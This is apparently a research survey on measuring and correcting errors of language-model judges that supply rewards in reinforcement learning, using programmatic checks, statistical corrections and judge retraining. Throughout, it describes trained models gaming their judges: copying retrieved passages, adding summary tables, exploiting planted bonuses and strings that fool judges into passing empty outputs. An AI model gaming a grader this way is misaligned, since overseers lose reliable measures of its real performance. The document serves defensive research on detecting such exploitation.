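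*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) builds office tasks that read like open-ended requests. Its system chooses the solution and success criteria first, then generates the data and the question. In one task, a purchasing manager has heard that his Asia-Pacific vendors are doing fine and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The question doesn't mention deliveries, but the agent has to find the delivery log, select the 96 relevant deliveries and count the 78 that arrived on time. It then has to find the company's 90% threshold and avoid an 85% threshold that applies to something else. The check accepts an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25%.

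The manager's question gives little sign that a program will grade the reply. AutoGym also makes tasks easier or harder as the agent changes, easier where the success rate is below 30% and harder where it is above 80%. These adjustments would suit an audit, which can measure the judge's false positives only while the agent still fails some tasks.

AutoGym's validation step rejects any task with a second, equally defensible answer. A request for a report on heat pumps may have dozens of defensible answers, and judges tend to make more mistakes on ambiguous work. The audit could therefore underestimate the judge's error rate even if the agent treated checked and unchecked tasks identically.

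The judge has to grade look-alikes without the reference answer, as on any checked task, and withholding it can change the error rate a lot. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges grade free-text answers about perovskite solar cells, for which a program had computed the right numbers. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers with the right number in its prompt and 58% without it. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted 46% without it.

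Checked and unchecked tasks are most alike when they all come from the same pool and the check doesn't affect the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models against their own judgments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and kept an exact-match check hidden from the judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, it must have passed at least 65% of the wrong ones at the start and at least 92.5% at the end.

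### Partial checks inside open-ended answers

Many open-ended answers contain something that a program can check, such as a total, a quotation from a source or a known name. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, the developers searched for the reference answer in the responses that the judge had marked correct and found it in only 6.7% of them. That is about 6% of all responses, close to the judged accuracy of 5% before the jump. The search can miss correct answers that use different words, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and the judged accuracy of 95%.

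With a partial check, the program and the judge grade the same response to the same prompt, so the agent has no separate set of checked tasks to recognize. But if the partial check contributes to the reward, the agent can still learn to get the checkable part right and neglect the rest. Trainers can avoid this by using the partial check only to measure the judge's errors.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) used a partial check to find a failure that a judge would have missed. The models answered questions using retrieved passages. Their training reward came from easily computed measures of wording, such as the overlap between answer and passage, rather than from a judge. These measures stood in for the criteria that judges without a reference answer apply. The models learned to copy the passages word for word, which such a judge would rate as highly faithful to the source.

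Nagori then checked the models' answers against the known answers in PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The trained models averaged 21% accuracy, down from 51% before training. Across 12 retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). The experiment shows that outputs suited to a judge's criteria can contain far fewer right answers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the judge's scores had been the reward.

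The check also distinguished harmful gaming from harmless gaming. Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer. When a model stated its answer before it began copying, the answer was still there and the copied text only added clutter. Models that repeated the question inside tags remained as accurate as before.

In Nagori's results, RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure of whether an answer is supported by its source, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers. A trainer who compared only the rollouts with two grades would leave out many of the worst outputs, so the audit should record missing grades and report how often they occur.

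Changing the reward to prevent gaming can also backfire. Across six random seeds, the copying rate was 0.99 with an added penalty for poor formatting and 0.27 with output cleanup alone.

### Work that no program can check

A partial check can confirm the facts in a report and miss whether it explains anything. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) includes a pair of reports on reinforcement learning for small language models. Three judges all preferred the report with more recent citations and specific benchmark results. Only the other report covered the item with the most weight in the rubric (6 of 18 points), which was explaining why distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, works better. A program that verified the dates and figures could easily have agreed with the judges.

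Using a different judge wouldn't have helped much either. *DeepResearch RewardBench* finds that every family of judges it tests makes this kind of mistake, rewarding qualities that the rubric doesn't ask for, at about the same rate. It attributes the mistake to a gap between how language models evaluate reports and what the rubrics measure.

Matters of taste may have no right answer to check against. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sections of academic papers, and both models then judged these against the sections human experts had written. The judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers treated the expert writing as the better standard and tuned the judges' rubrics on human-written sections, after which the judges preferred the human versions on new papers. Someone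 who prefers the models' prose could say that the tuning only taught the judges the opposite taste, and no program can settle that dispute.

A program can only partly check novelty. It can search earlier papers for the same theorem or experiment. If it finds nothing, the idea may be original, or earlier researchers may have considered it and not thought it worth publishing.

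## What trainers do with the estimate

A trainer who sees the judge's error rate during a run can do anything from flagging the run, so that someone reads the rollouts, to stopping it. In either case, the trainer must first decide which error rates to act on.

### Stopping or flagging a run

The simplest rule is a threshold, such as a false positive rate above 30%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, published in September 2026, gives reasons to doubt that one threshold would work for every judge. Its researchers screened 52 language models as judges, chose 12, and used their rubric grades to train Qwen3 agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with three leading models, used as references, on a fixed set of responses. Their measure was the F1 score, which is 1 when the judge and the reference credit exactly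 the same criteria.

On the hard medical questions, two Gemma judges had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, and the 8-billion-parameter agents trained on their grades did equally well (0.34 on a scale with a maximum of 1). Qwen3 8B had an F1 score of about 0.76 as a judge, but training on its grades made agents worse. LFM2 24B scored only 0.54, but training on its grades still improved the 8-billion-parameter agent, though it made a 1.7-billion-parameter agent much worse. A trainer who required an F1 score of at least 0.7 would have rejected LFM2 and accepted Qwen3 8B.

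Requiring a minimum accuracy didn't help much in choosing a judge. Agents trained with the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate finished an average of 0.027 behind those trained with the best judge, compared with about 0.028 for the cheapest judge regardless of accuracy. Always using Gemma 4 26B reduced the gap to 0.010, but the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the reference models, and always picking the cheapest judge cost 99.7% less.

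The study is good evidence that an inexpensive judge can train an agent well. It is weaker evidence about what error rate is safe during a run, because the researchers measured agreement on fixed responses and did not specifically test whether agents could exploit the judges. Their runs also lasted only about 100 steps. In four of the six runs in which agents exploited a planted bonus for features such as self-praise, exploitation started later than that.

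Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made agents worse and judges with 92% or more made them better, which leaves the effect of accuracies in between unclear. Even random errors do different amounts of damage at similar rates. In another study in their survey, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of a run without errors, but reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A low Youden's J is a reason to replace a judge, but a judge with a high one still needs monitoring.

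A rising rate is a better warning than a high one, but it can have innocent causes. The agent's remaining failures may be subtler, or the check may be rejecting more correct work. To tell these apart from exploitation, the trainer can see whether the false positives share a feature. The table uses the earlier judge, which passes 80% of failed reports with a summary table and 5% of other failures, and counts 256 double-graded failures at a time:

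| Situation | Failures with a table that the judge passes | Other failures that the judge passes | False positive rate | Share of false positives with a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 4 of 5 | 13 of 251 | 6.6% | 24% |
| Later, the agent writes more tables | 21 of 26 | 12 of 230 | 12.9% | 64% |
| Later, the other failures are subtler | 4 of 5 | 29 of 251 | 12.9% | 12% |

The rate has doubled in both later situations, but only in the first of these has the agent found something it can keep repeating.

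The trainer may not know which feature to look for, but a program can test many. If the judge passes 5% of ordinary failures, the chance that it passes at least four out of five by luck is about 3 in 100,000. A trainer who tested 1,000 features, each appearing in five failures, would see this happen by luck in only about 3% of searches. The trainer can therefore detect the pattern even at the start of the run, when the overall rate is only 6.6%. The five failures have to come from different tasks, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on attempts at the same task.

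A language model can also look for features that are hard to count. Gupta and Joshi report that showing a detector ten rollouts for comparison raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63 on artificial exploits by coding agents, but the detector still missed most exploits that depended on the meaning of the code. In the experiments with planted bonuses, an auditing agent that wasn't shown the judge flagged all six exploited runs.

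The evidence favours treating the trend in the estimate as a reason to investigate, and acting when a feature accounts for a growing share of the false positives. The trainer can then suspend updates from judged tasks, continue training on checked ones, and return to a saved copy of the agent from before the feature spread. The saved copies have to go back further than the audit's rolling window, because with a 40-step window the agent may have been practising the feature for dozens of steps by the time the audit's reading changes.

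### Correcting the reward

Instead of stopping, the trainer can use the error rates to adjust the judge's grades. If mistakes depend only on whether the rollout succeeded, the judge's reward $r$ averages FPR for failures and FPR plus J for successes, as before. Reversing that relationship gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a single grade. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 5%, a pass becomes a reward of 1.07 and a fail becomes −0.27. The judge passes 95% of successful rollouts and 20% of failed ones, so the corrected rewards average 1 for successful rollouts and 0 for failed ones.

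In GRPO, the correction has no effect if the trainer applies it before the group comparison. The four heat-pump reports show why. Only A is good, but the judge passes both A and B. The last column lists the weights from a different correction, explained below.

| Report | Judge's reward | Corrected reward | Advantage from the judge's rewards | Advantage from the corrected rewards | Forward weight |
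|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | 1.07 | +1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| B (bad) | 1 | 1.07 | +1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| C (bad) | 0 | −0.27 | −1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| D (bad) | 0 | −0.27 | −1 | −1 | −0.95 |

The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The correction shifts and stretches the rewards, and normalizing undoes both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the resulting advantages exactly match the original ones.

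If the trainer leaves out the division, as the *Olmo 3* recipe does, the advantages become ±0.67 instead of ±0.5. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that the correction then recovers the right update on average, but does so only approximately in standard GRPO. If the judge's error rate is the same on every task, the correction has the same effect as a higher learning rate. It matters more when the judge's accuracy varies between tasks. For example, if J is 0.9 on maths and 0.5 on reports, the correction strengthens the updates from reports by a factor of 1.8 relative to those from maths.

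Cai and colleagues apply the correction after normalization, so that normalization doesn't cancel it. One of their methods, the backward correction, weights each rollout in the update by its corrected reward. These weights become large when J is small. With a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 20%, they are +1.67 and −1.67, so each of the judge's mistakes distorts the update more.

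Their other method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. A pass gets a weight equal to that rate, and a fail gets the rate minus 1. Successful rollouts then have an average weight of 0, because the judge passes 95% of them at +0.05 and fails 5% at −0.95. Failed rollouts average −0.75, which is −J. The update makes failures less probable, and since the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, successes become more probable.

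Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with the false negative rate that they had estimated by having TinyV recheck some of a rule-based checker's rejections. They compared four sources of reward and averaged the results over six maths benchmarks:

| Agent | Before training | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules, with wrong rejections in the sample reversed | Rules, with the forward correction |
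|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Merely reversing the wrong rejections that TinyV found did worse than the rules alone for three of the four agents. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that are a more direct precedent for an audit. In these, the flip rates of reward models came from a labelled calibration set, and the corrected rewards gained up to 6.7 points on maths.

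The estimated rate doesn't have to be exact. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong rates, the forward correction changed little. The backward correction still worked with rates that were too low but did worse with rates that were too high, because overestimating the rate shrinks the correction's denominator. A trainer who uses the backward correction and has a wide confidence interval should therefore choose a rate towards the interval's lower end.

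Both corrections assume that the judge's errors don't depend on what the agent wrote. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a case where the errors do depend on it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key that was half wrong, using incorrect answers the model itself had given. Earlier work had used the same answers, but 16.4% of them were actually correct, so Zhu and Kang removed those first. Even with the true error rates, the forward correction did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. All of the improved training methods they tried, including this one, finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with a clean answer key.

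An agent is likely to repeat a wrong answer that it produced itself. When the whole key was wrong, the agent's average reward was 149% higher than with a correct key. It was rewarded for mistakes it already made, which made it more confident in them.

Zhu and Kang found the same failure when people made the mistakes. They took 600 training tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained with the original labels than with the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help, and it made one of the models significantly worse.

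A judge with an exploitable error has the same problem. Suppose that 20% of failed reports have a summary table, so the judge's false positive rate is 20%. On average, the correction changes the rewards as follows:

| Report | Judge's average reward | Corrected average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Failed, with a table | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failed, without a table | 0.05 | −0.20 |

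The failed report with a table still earns four fifths of the reward for a good one, and the gap between its reward and that of other failures has grown from 0.75 to 1. A trainer who knows that tables affect the judge's errors could use a separate rate for reports with tables. But J is only 0.15 for those reports, so a pass would earn 1.33 and a fail −5.33, and a few grades would dominate the update. Changing the judge's instructions or retraining it is more practical. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an error that the agent can exploit.

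### Retraining the judge

Every disagreement in the audit is also a training example for the judge, because the check supplies the right grade. Kimi K2's developers use checked tasks this way. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), they first use examples of preferred answers to teach the model to judge, and they wrote some of its rubrics specifically to prevent exploitation.

The report credits the whole procedure with improvements in areas such as creative writing and complex reasoning. However, its main results don't compare the model with one whose judge received no updates, so they can't show how much the updates contributed. The finished model's 85% win rate on the creative writing tasks of the benchmark Arena-Hard doesn't show this either, because Liu and colleagues' much smaller agent scored even higher on those tasks by misleading the benchmark's judge.

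There is clearer evidence that retraining can remove a known weakness. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, several runs collapsed because the judge accepted outputs with no solution. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on the strings that had fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42 and that all eight collapses disappeared. But when the researchers searched for new strings, these still fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so an error rate measured on the old strings, which would have been close to zero, would have missed the remaining weakness.

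*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on checked tasks first and then froze it. The judge grades agents that operate computers, where the last few screenshots may not show whether, for example, a file was saved. The judge lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded. If the screenshots don't show whether those conditions hold, it sends a second model to inspect the computer, up to twice.

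The judge first trained by imitating a larger model's gradings, limited to those that matched the check's result. It then trained on new rollouts with a reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for wrong ones, both of which were larger if it hadn't inspected anything. The developers recorded the check's result before the inspection began, because inspecting a computer can change its state.

All of this training used desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter judge then agreed with the check on separate rollouts:

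| Tasks | Judge with instructions only | Trained judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 73.7% | 82.0% | 8.3 points |
| Phone | 73.5% | 77.5% | 4.0 points |
| Web | 61.5% | 62.8% | 1.3 points |

GPT-5.4, given only instructions, averaged 68.1% over the three, below the trained judge's 74.1%. Using the frozen judge as the reward for training an agent raised its success over four attempts by 3.2 points, and by 5.4 points on tasks with several applications that the agent had not trained on. This is direct evidence that a judge trained against checks can improve an agent, although every task in the experiment had a check.

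The table also shows why the trainer should reserve some types of checked task for measurement, as the Kimi K2 developers could. Measuring the judge only on new tasks of a type it has practised on is not enough, since it gained 8 points on new desktop rollouts but only about 1 point on websites. Smaller judges gained much more on all three kinds of task, so the size of this difference depends on the model.

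Any split of the audit between training the judge and measuring its errors should be by whole tasks, because two rollouts of the same task are too similar to put one on each side. Splitting also makes the estimate less precise. If half of the audit goes to training the judge, measuring a 20% false positive rate to within 5 points takes a window of 32 steps instead of the earlier 16.

Each update to the judge makes the older error counts obsolete, because they describe a judge that is no longer in use. The trainer can keep the measurement rollouts and have the new judge grade them again. If it makes fewer mistakes, it has improved, but the agent may not have tried to exploit it yet. Freezing the judge, as in *VeriCUA*, keeps the counts comparable but gives the agent an unchanging judge to exploit.

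### Moving checks to where the errors are

A trainer can also leave the judge unchanged and use more of the checks where it makes mistakes. This makes the most sense when a check could run on any rollout but there aren't enough resources to run it on all of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in maths training without an answer key. The agent attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. As the most common answers become wrong more often, training reinforces them, and performance collapses.

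The researchers could buy true answers for 20% of the problems and tried different ways of choosing them. One method looks for the problems where a true answer would change the update most. It compares the advantages $A$ that a group would get from the true answer with the advantages $\tilde A$ that it gets from the popular answer:

$$s = \|A - \tilde A\|_2$$

If A is the only good report of the four, $s$ is 1.84 when the judge passes A and B, and 3.27 when it passes only B. So the researchers would use a true answer on the group where the judge passes only B, because the rewards there push the agent further in the wrong direction.

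Calculating $s$ requires the true answers, so the researchers used it only as an ideal reference. Their practical method, CARE, trains small classifiers on the agent's rollouts to predict which popular answers are right and which true answers would matter most. It keeps the popular answers that are probably right, buys true ones for the 20% with the highest predicted value, and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks:

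| True answers used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by $s$ | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying true answers for randomly chosen problems did no better than supplying none. Choosing the problems by $s$ gained 3 to 4 points over random choice for the two larger models but nothing for the smallest. CARE did best, and part of its advantage probably comes from dropping doubtful problems. Random choice also did better when the researchers dropped all the problems that had only a popular answer. The errors came from the agent's own votes, not from a separate judge, so the result applies to an audited run only by analogy.

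In a run that mixes repairs with research reports, the trainer can't use a program to check more of the reports. If the judge's false positives cluster on summary tables, the closest substitutes are to add checked tasks that call for documents with tables and to have people grade more of the reports that contain tables.

Targeted checks distort the measured error rate, as in the earlier critic example. Suppose that a program could check every rollout, that 1,000 rollouts have failed, and that 100 of them contain a table. The judge passes 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, so its false positive rate is 12.5%. The trainer checks every rollout with a table and a random 20% of the others:

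| Failed rollouts | Total | Checked | Errors found | Weight per rollout | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a table | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Without a table | 900 | 180 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 89 | | 125 |

The plain count gives 89 errors in 280 failures, or 32%. With the weights described earlier, the estimate is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, which is correct. The targeted sample also has a smaller margin of error than 280 failures drawn at random, about ±2.6 points compared with ±3.3, because the trainer has checked every failure in the group where the judge errs most.

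The weights work only if the trainer records each rollout's chance of selection at the time and no rollout has a chance of zero. Suppose the trainer checks 20% of all rollouts until step 200 and then starts checking every rollout that contains a table. The unweighted error rate would jump from about 12.5% to 32% even though neither the agent nor the judge had changed, and a trainer who stops the run when the rate rises would stop it needlessly.
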